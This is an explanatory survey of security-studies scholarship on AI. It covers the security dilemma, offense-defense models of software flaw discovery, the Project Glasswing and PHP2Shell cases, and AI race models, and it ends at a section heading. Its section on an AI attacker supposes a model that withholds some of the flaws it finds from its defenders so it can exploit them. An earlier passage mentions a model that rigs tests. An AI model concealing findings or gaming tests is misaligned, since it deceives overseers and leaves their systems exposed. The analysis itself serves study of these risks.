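# International relations and security studies scholarship on AI as a strategic technology

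## What international relations and security studies are, and how they came to AI

International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states and other actors deal with each other with no government above them. Security studies is the part of IR that covers war, force and threats to states and people, and strategic studies is its branch on the use of force. Over the past decade, scholars in these fields have begun to write about artificial intelligence as a strategic technology, one that could shift power between states. They mostly use theories that earlier scholars developed for armies, navies and nuclear weapons.

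Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". He admitted that any boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but argued that widening the field to include poverty, AIDS and environmental damage, as some writers wanted, would destroy its coherence without helping to solve those problems. He also noted that security scholars prefer to study things national leaders can change, such as military doctrine or the size of forces. A danger that no government intends, and that starts inside a company's computers, fits awkwardly into a field defined this way.

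People in the field work for universities, think tanks or governments. University scholars write for peer-reviewed journals and need tenure. Think tanks produce analysis for governments and the public, often with money from the agencies they advise. Government officials have access to classified information but little time to read. People can move easily between these jobs. Michael Horowitz, whose articles on AI come up repeatedly below, directs a research center at the University of Pennsylvania and holds a fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He has also run the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, according to USCC's *Michael Horowitz Bio* (2026).

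Scholars also engage with policy in less dramatic ways. In *The Cult of the Relevant*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2023) surveyed 971 IR scholars in the United States and found that some engagement is the norm. Most of it consists of op-eds, blog posts and media appearances, which take little time and carry the scholar's name. Seventy percent saw a professional benefit in such work, although a majority thought their own universities did not reward it at promotion. The survey behind *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* found that US officials in security, trade and development frequently engage with academic ideas. Walt thought much of the output of consultants and defense-funded think tanks was closer to propaganda than to scholarship, though he allowed that some policy analysis is careful and good.

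### What counts as evidence

A case study examines one crisis or war closely to explain its course. Statistical work looks for patterns across many crises or wars. A formal model starts from stated assumptions about what actors want and know, and derives what they would do. Experiments vary one factor and observe the result. *Is Multi-Method Research More Convincing Than Single-Method Research?* draws on a database of 9,033 articles from twelve leading journals between 1980 and 2018, and finds that only 4.1% combined case studies with statistics. The share rose to 7.5% in the last five years of that period, but security journals publish this combination less often than other journals do. Readers therefore usually have to combine different kinds of evidence from separate articles themselves.

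Most of these methods require past events to study. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only against Japan, and Walt describes how the early nuclear strategists relied instead on game theory, supplemented with analogies and historical anecdotes. Scholars of AI face a similar problem. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that the evidence needed to judge AI's effect on nuclear stability empirically does not yet exist.

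Wargames are one way around the gap. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, discusses a proposal by Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider to use them as a research method. They define a wargame as a game in which human players act in a scenario with rules and face the consequences of their moves. It need not involve a war. The players can be former officials, who are better subjects than students, and a researcher can run the game several times with one detail changed. Tecott likes the idea but lists reasons for caution. Players don't actually face the death of millions. The opening scenario may drive the result, an adversary's thinking is hard to represent, and the referees who decide what each move achieves sometimes steer the game toward the outcome they want. She advises keeping wargames for questions on which real data are scarce, as they are for most questions about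 advanced AI.

Surveys also fill the gap by asking experts what they expect. The answers are good evidence of what the experts believe, but their value as evidence about AI depends on how much the experts know about it.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

IR scholars call the absence of a world government *anarchy*. When a state breaks its word, nobody above it can enforce the bargain. The term doesn't imply chaos, since states trade and sign treaties all the time. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to work out the consequences. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. For states, staying put means disarming and chasing the rabbit means arming. Every state likes mutual disarmament best, then being the only one armed,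 then an arms competition, and likes being disarmed among armed rivals least.

A state that prefers mutual disarmament may still arm because it is unsure that the other side will disarm. Suppose mutual disarmament is worth 4 to a state, being the only one armed 3, mutual armament 2, and being the only one disarmed 1. If *p* is the chance that the other side disarms, disarming is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarming is better only if *p* is above one half. If a state caught disarmed will be destroyed, and the value of that outcome falls from 1 to −8, *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The numbers are only an illustration, since Jervis ranks the outcomes without assigning them values, but they show why he puts the fear of being exploited at the center of the problem. A government can sincerely prefer peace, be 90% sure that its neighbor will disarm,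 and still arm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the harsher game that Jervis compares with the stag hunt, being the only one armed is the best outcome, and in a single round arming is the rational choice whatever *p* is.

States also face a difficulty that the hunters do not, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis remarks that they often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy. Each side's precautions lead the other to respond in kind, and both end up no better off. This is the *security dilemma*, a phrase that the Quincy Institute's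 *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* traces to John Herz in 1950.

Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, trace the dilemma to uncertainty about motives. Governments cannot be sure of each other's intentions, and weapons are poor evidence of them. A missile shield looks defensive on its own but threatening alongside missiles that could strike first, which is how Russian and Chinese planners have read American plans for one. Booth and Wheeler add that a government no longer faces a security dilemma once it has concluded that its rival is a threat, a condition that people who apply the idea to AI tend to forget. If Washington and Beijing each want dominance in AI for its own sake, reassurance will not help much, because neither has misread the other.

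Jervis asked why, given all this, we are "not all dead." Part of his answer was that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

### What makes a technology strategic

Politicians call many things strategic, sometimes only to get funding for them. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to define the word more precisely. They argue that an asset deserves attention from the highest levels of the state when it is important and has *rivalrous externalities*. An externality is an effect on people other than the buyer and seller. It is rivalrous when one state's gain from it comes at another's expense. Companies have little reason to take such effects into account on their own.

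The hydrogen bomb is the obvious nuclear example. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash program to build it. Advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union built one first, while opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive building it second.

Railways are a less obvious case and perhaps a better guide to AI. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but not much worse off either, so the memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. Unlike hydrogen bombs, railways also had civilian customers, who paid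 to ship goods, and this commercial demand spread railways around the world so fast that no country could hold a lead in them for long.

Much of the disagreement about AI in this field is about which of these it resembles. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, reject the nuclear comparison and propose another comparison, to oil, because private firms dominate both industries and both depend on vulnerable supply chains.

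### Terms for AI and its dangers

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. Neither term is precisely defined. Horowitz calls AGI a moving target because people thought a computer that could win at chess would be intelligent, but once a computer did win, they called it programming and made Go the new test.

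*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, as when a terrorist group gets a model to help it design a pathogen. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A minor example is a coding model that learns to rig the tests instead of fixing the program. *Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Misalignment can exist without loss of control, since people can still retrain or shut down a badly behaved system. One disaster can involve more than one of these, for instance if a spy agency steals a model to attack a rival and then cannot stop the model.

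### From the bomb to AGI

The field's experience with nuclear weapons, an earlier frightening technology, shapes how it approaches AI. Until the Second World War, soldiers did most of the thinking about strategy. Nuclear weapons made much of what they knew obsolete, and civilians took over the subject between about 1955 and 1965, a period Walt calls the golden age of security studies. These civilians included the economist Thomas Schelling, the physicist Herman Kahn and the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter, and many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Defense Department. With no established experts in their way, they produced the basic ideas about deterrence, escalation and arms control. Some of this work was pure deduction, but Wohlstetter's work on what makes a nuclear balance stable grew out of a practical study of how vulnerable American bomber bases were.

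Scholars in the field still treat this as the model for how they can help a government that faces something new. Walt's account of the strategists' weaknesses gets less attention. He says they offered little evidence for their recommendations. They took Soviet hostility for granted and studied how to deter it, but seldom asked what caused it, and he suspects that working for the Defense Department encouraged an overly military view. The golden age ended in the mid-1960s, when strategists had reached questions their theory could not settle, the leading figures had trained few successors in the universities, and the Vietnam War had made the subject unfashionable. The field began to revive in the mid-1970s and drew more on history and social science.

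AI entered this revived field as a question about military innovation. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI is closer to the internal combustion engine or electricity than to any weapon. It is an enabler that can steer a drone, sort through surveillance video or help a commander manage a battle. Its effect on the balance of power therefore depends on who can put it to use. Britain, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but at first used its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval war. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, Horowitz argued, it will spread quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If it needs specialized military research, or computing power that only the richest can afford, the leaders will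 pull further ahead.

The article set AGI aside because Horowitz thought narrow systems, each built for one task, were the most likely to affect armies over the next two decades, and because experts disagreed about whether more general systems were near. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. The choice was sensible in 2018, but it meant that one of the field's early landmarks on AI contained little about systems with aims of their own.

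Other scholars with the same training turned to that problem. Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale who studied peace between great powers until 2016. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the University of Oxford, and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He brought his earlier subject into his work on AI. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In May 2018 Remco Zwetsloot ran a two-week bootcamp at Yale on arms control and arms races in AI. The resulting reading list, Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018), includes Jervis and Schelling alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that made the case for fearing an AI takeover. Zwetsloot conceded that almost none of the readings on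 strategy mentioned AI, but he thought them highly relevant if avoiding catastrophe would require international cooperation.

Mainstream IR stayed closer to Horowitz's approach. In *AI IR*, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) described a thriving but fragmented literature on topics such as autonomous weapons and synthetic images, and were wary of talk about an "AI revolution". *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller 2026) introduced a special issue on how AI affects the decision to go to war.

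AGI became a topic for strategists in 2025. In February, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the national security problems AGI could pose. In March, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, joined former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The spring 2026 issue of the Texas National Security Review published reflections on Schelling alongside new essays on AI and cyber operations. In his contribution, however, Horowitz again discussed only algorithms built for specific tasks and left out AGI.

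By December 2026 that line is hard to maintain. General-purpose models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Methods for making these systems act as their developers intend, and for detecting when they don't, are still unreliable. Security scholars know a great deal about how frightened governments behave toward each other. What can we learn from that knowledge about catastrophic risk from AI, and where does it stop being useful, especially if the danger comes from the AI systems themselves?

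## Offense-defense theory: does AI favor attackers?

Jervis asks whether attack is easier than defense and whether states can tell the two apart. The possible answers give four possible worlds. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a neighbor's army and take its land than to defend one's own.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors. | The dilemma exists, but modest forces can keep everyone fairly safe. |
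| **Attack and defense look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can pay. An aggressor's choice of weapons gives some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Before 1914, European leaders believed they lived in something close to the doubly dangerous world. Bismarck's quick, easy victories had persuaded them that attacking worked, so they lined up allies early, armed heavily and expected whoever mobilized first to gain a decisive lead. Then trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that leaders who understood this would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. By 1939 the British and French had learned that lesson and expected another stalemate, but in 1940 Germany overran France in six weeks. Governments act on the balance they believe exists, and great powers misjudged it twice in one generation, even with weapons they already owned.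 That is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI favors attackers or defenders.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A program that searches a company's own code for flaws to fix can also search a rival's code for flaws to exploit. A photograph of a data center doesn't show what the chips inside are computing. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes advanced AI as inherently dual-use and, with some exceptions, neutral between attack and defense. AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, and its column depends on the offense-defense balance.

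Corsi and colleagues lean toward the view that AI favors attackers, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. For example, almost anyone can make a deepfake, but catching deepfakes takes cooperation among many platforms. They also point out that the same system can favor attack in one field and defense in another, so the question has no single answer, and it helps to ask it about one kind of attack at a time.

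People usually ask whether AI favors attackers because they fear war. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will be better able to use force and more afraid of others using it, which makes arms races and war more likely, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a summary from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes this, using a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. This last result may hold for armies, but it would not hold for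 an engineered pandemic.

### A ratio of costs

Jervis used "advantage" in two senses. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which matters most for arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given both sides' existing forces, which matters most in a crisis. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed treating the advantage of striking first as a separate subject. They defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio means a safer defender. If the defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need to spend $30 billion to take its territory, the balance is 3:1.

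The standard objection is that weapons matter less than how armies use them. France and Britain also had tanks in 1940, but the Germans used theirs differently, as the American and Japanese navies did with aircraft carriers. Stephen Biddle, who studies how armies fight, has argued that doctrine and tactics explain more about who wins than technology does. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids this problem by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can, but that assumption excludes much of what decides real wars. More than two decades later, Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether a meaningful offense-defense balance exists.

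The objection has some force for AI. A model that finds flaws in software is no use to a defender who lacks the staff to fix them, and the events of 2026 depended largely on whether defenders had that staff.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance can change as spending grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, illustrate this with a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it. Doubling the spending to complete the wall makes it far more than twice as effective. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan exploited the gap.

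Their model of an invasion works in a similar way. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the front. The attacker masses its army at a few points, up to a limit on how many troops can usefully fight in one place, and needs local superiority of, say, two to one to break through. For example, a front might have ten points, with one unit defined as the largest force that fits at any of them.

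When each side has one unit, the attacker sends everything to a single point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through. With four, 0.8 gets through, and with five, nothing does, because the defender now has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there. As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first and then the defender does. Biddle and colleagues found the same pattern in 1991 with a much more complex model that had several dozen parameters.

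This matters for AI because better software has much the same effect as a bigger budget. Once a program can search for flaws in other programs, running a thousand copies costs little more than the computing power. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore built a second model, about *zero days*, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers do not.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the attacker can use 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws on average. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when *p* is 0.5, 9 again when *p* is 0.9, and about 1 when *p* is 0.99.

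When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones. If each has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw (*p* = 0.1), the attacker finds ten out of 100, and the defender has fixed only one of those ten. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that this overlap is too small for defenders to gain much by hunting for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion at low levels of effort but contradicts it at high ones, when the defender has found nearly every flaw and few remain for only the attacker to find.

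The two sides may also find the same flaws more often than they would by chance, particularly if both use the same AI model. This overlap helps the defender. If both found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would hold none that the defender hadn't fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They thought automation would favor defense in the long run if tools could find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. In 2019 that was a distant prospect, since people still found flaws that automated tools missed.

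### Finding flaws and fixing them

The example assumes that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If the defender has fixed only a share *q* of the flaws it found by the time the attacker strikes, the attacker has 100*p*(1 − *qp*) usable flaws on average.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
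| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 78.4 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |

Unless the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds, the shift toward defense never happens, and every improvement in the search tools helps the attacker, even if the tools become perfect. This result is much less reassuring than the original one, and it depends on maintenance work that has little to do with how capable the AI is.

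Unequal access to AI models also matters, because whoever gets the better model first has a large advantage while the lead lasts. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds them independently, an attacker that finds 90% of them will have, on average, 81 left to exploit after a defender that finds 10% has fixed everything it found. With the rates reversed, the attacker will have one left on average.

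Attackers also often need only one flaw. At *p* = 0.99, if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker holds one flaw on average but still has about a 63% chance of holding at least one. To push that chance below 5%, both sides would have to find about 99.95% of all flaws. In practice, a single flaw rarely gives an intruder everything, because good defenders have several layers of protection and watch for break-ins. Still, even if defense "wins in the long run", attacks may continue, though they would be rare and expensive.

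### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

These questions became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to a group of companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software first. Through this effort, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic was trying to raise defenders' chance of finding each flaw before attackers' chance caught up.

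By late May, about 50 partners in the search had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful, but it had reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, check 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as high or critical.

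Fixing the flaws went less well. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain such open-source software, and they had patched 75, about one in seven. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The one-in-seven figure makes things look worse than they were, because Anthropic counted early in the 90 days the industry usually allows for a fix and probably missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. Even so, the company concluded that the slow part of security work was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. When Anthropic expanded the project, it said it would shift its help from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

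Companies that used another Claude model on their own code were faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They owned the code and paid the programmers, while open-source projects often rely on volunteers who have to coordinate with strangers. This fits the older argument about doctrine and skill, since defenders with similar tools gained far more when they were organized to act on the results.

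The head start was also short. Anthropic released a restricted version of the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, according to CNAS. Other companies were catching up, and models that anyone can download tend to follow the leading models after some months. Defenders benefit from such a lead only if they use it to fix their systems.

### The PHP emergency

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes several bugs that researchers found in 2024 in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The bugs looked worrying but went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines that ran PHP. Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that the number of flaws is fixed failed in this case. A better AI model can make harmless bugs dangerous, so defenders have more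 to fix even when nobody has written new code.

About ten weeks passed between the discovery and the patch. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the repair touched about 200 files and needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, said that consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists had also delayed one of the fixes for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

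A week before the patch came out, security team member Daubois (2026) described the team in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. In September, Barron (2026) explained in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that AI tools had added to their work by bringing in a flood of reports, many about bugs that were worth fixing but were not security flaws.

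Identifiers for the flaws leaked on October 20, and the project released its fixes the next day. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation told everyone who ran PHP to update immediately. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attempts to use the flaws had begun on October 17, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A published fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from it where to look on machines that haven't been updated.

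Whittaker wrote at the end of October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI stressed that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This was a success for defense, but a criminal group that made the same discovery in August and kept quiet could have had ten weeks or more with no patch available.

By December, people in the industry were debating whether they had overreacted. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) took up the question, which is hard to settle because a disaster that defenders prevent looks much like one that was never going to happen. In November, PHP's developers had to fix seven more critical flaws, including one that the October emergency repair had left unfixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

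Both cases fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction about the long run reasonably well. Defenders can find flaws in bulk, and software checked this way should be harder to attack. The problem is the transition, when many security practitioners expect attackers to gain first. How long it lasts depends on how fast people can write, test and install fixes. Paying for more maintainers would probably shorten it more than another tool for finding bugs.

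### Where defense may never catch up

More investment does not always end up favoring defense, but Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together ensure it does. The defender must be safe wherever it has full coverage, and enough investment must let it cover every possible line of attack. Until then, it must have gaps the attacker can exploit. The overall result must also depend on the results at individual points, so that an attack that fails at all of them fails altogether.

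Missile defense probably can't achieve full coverage. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles get through if ten come in, and twenty get through if a hundred come in. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Equal increases in investment by both sides therefore help the attacker at every level of spending.

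Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but biological weapons look more like the missiles than the software. Defenders have no fixed list of pathogens to work through, because an attacker might alter one or make a new one. A software fix can reach millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people who are willing to take it. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine much more than these later steps. Masks and clean indoor air come closer to protecting against every possible attack, because they offer some protection against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, but they only help people who have them before the outbreak.

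### If the attacker is an AI system

All these models have two sides, each directed by people who choose how much to spend and what to attack or protect. AI is part of what they buy. Corsi and colleagues likewise define offensive AI as systems that someone designs or uses to attack. Several of the models' assumptions do not hold when an AI system attacks on its own behalf.

In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the attacker could be the same model the defender uses to search for them. If the model finds 99 flaws but reports only 94, the defender fixes those 94 and has good reason to think the program is safe. The attacker is left with the five unreported flaws. If the attacker and defender had instead used independent searchers of the same quality, the attacker would have been left with about one.

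When the attacker is an AI model that the defender uses, having the same tools no longer protects the defender, because the model controls which of its findings the defender sees. The ratio of attack costs to defense costs no longer means much, since the defender pays for the attacker's work. The model also doesn't need to break through a company's defenses if it already writes the company's code or runs its servers.

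Jervis's ways of easing the security dilemma don't carry over well to misaligned AI systems. They work when states arm out of fear and would be content behind a secure border, because clearly defensive weapons can then reassure them. A misaligned AI system has no border and may not act out of fear.

Some of the practical advice still applies. Well-patched software is harder for any intruder to break into, so work like Project Glasswing also makes it harder for an AI system to seize computers it has no permission to use. But the defender needs a way to check the model that searches for flaws. If a second model searched the program honestly and found 99% of the remaining flaws, the number of hidden flaws would fall from five to an average of 0.05.

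That calculation assumes that the second model doesn't share the first one's blind spots or its reasons for withholding information. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data, by similar methods. Offense-defense theory can't establish whether they would fail independently, because that depends on how AI systems work.

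## Arms races and arms control

The security dilemma often leads states to arm against each other. IR scholars commonly use Samuel Huntington's 1958 definition of an arms race, in which two states or alliances build up their arms step by step in peacetime because their aims conflict or they fear each other. This definition excludes buying weapons for domestic reasons, such as keeping a shipyard open, and competing over things that aren't arms.

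Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied war, had already put the idea into mathematics. In his model, a state with *x* units of arms and a rival with *y* units changes its stock each year by *ky* − *ax* + *g*. Here *k* is how strongly it reacts to the rival's arms, *a* is how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is its standing grievance. If two identical states have an *a* of 0.5 and a *g* of 2, each settles at 10 units when *k* is 0.3 and at 20 when *k* is 0.4. When *k* is 0.5 or more, both keep adding arms forever. A slightly stronger reaction to the rival can therefore double the arsenals or set off a runaway race, but the model has no point at which either state wins.

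Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit Samuel Huntington's definition of an arms race. Arms races involve unusually fast growth in military spending, and AI took up less than 1% of the American defense budget. But Scharre thought that belief in a race could lead militaries to field systems they hadn't tested properly, and that automation could speed up war until people lost control of it. Spending on AI has soared since then, but the definition still fits badly because companies do most of the spending, for commercial reasons.

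In *The Real AI Race* (2025), Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China. If they are right, a country could win one race while losing another, so the question of who is ahead has no single answer. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) don't share a definition of a race in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Several of them mean a competition to develop an undefined AGI-enabled weapon.

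The term used for the competition affects the choice of remedy. Limits on weapons make sense for the kind of arms race Richardson described. If the competitors are instead trying to reach a goal first, the main worry is that they will skip safety precautions, which is the subject of the best-known formal model of an AI race.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

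A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is high, but a team can win by being reckless when it is low.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For example, the model can represent two bitter rivals with *n* = 2, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

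If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both teams choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* of risk in the cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which here is 2/2 = 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

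If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level becomes *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or *c*/2 in this case. A weak team cuts corners because it seldom wins and so has little to lose by taking risks. The more capable team still always wins. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's average safety level is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

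If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the size of the lead, Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. When *e* = 1, it gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will try to overtake as long as it would still have some chance of succeeding itself. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to *s* = Δ, where the trailing team would have to drop its safety to zero to catch up. In general, the leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster with *e* = 1 is 5/12, or about 42%.

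Suppose the capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both are perfectly safe. If the stronger team knows only its own capability, it sets *s* at 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. If it knows both, it can see how close its rival is, so it sets *s* at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk.

The same formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
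|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Full information is sometimes safer than partial information, but complete ignorance is always safest.

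I would not want anyone to set policy by these percentages.

The model assumes that the winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses only once. In practice, careful testing can also save time by catching a flaw that would have caused trouble later. The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous a given shortcut is, which excludes teams that sincerely but wrongly believe their systems are safe.

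The finding about information is also narrower than it sounds, because the teams learn about each other's capabilities but can't observe each other's precautions or make binding promises about them. A government that could check its rival's precautions would be in a much better position than one that knew only the rival's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and shared discoveries as ways out of the equilibrium.

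*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models races between states for technologies whose accidents can harm everyone. It finds that close races are often, but not always, more dangerous. Helping the more careful country pull ahead can backfire, because a state that has fallen far behind may see a gamble as its only chance. The earlier model of competing teams seemed to justify such help, since a bigger lead always made the leader safer when the teams had full information.

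### Is it safer to go faster?

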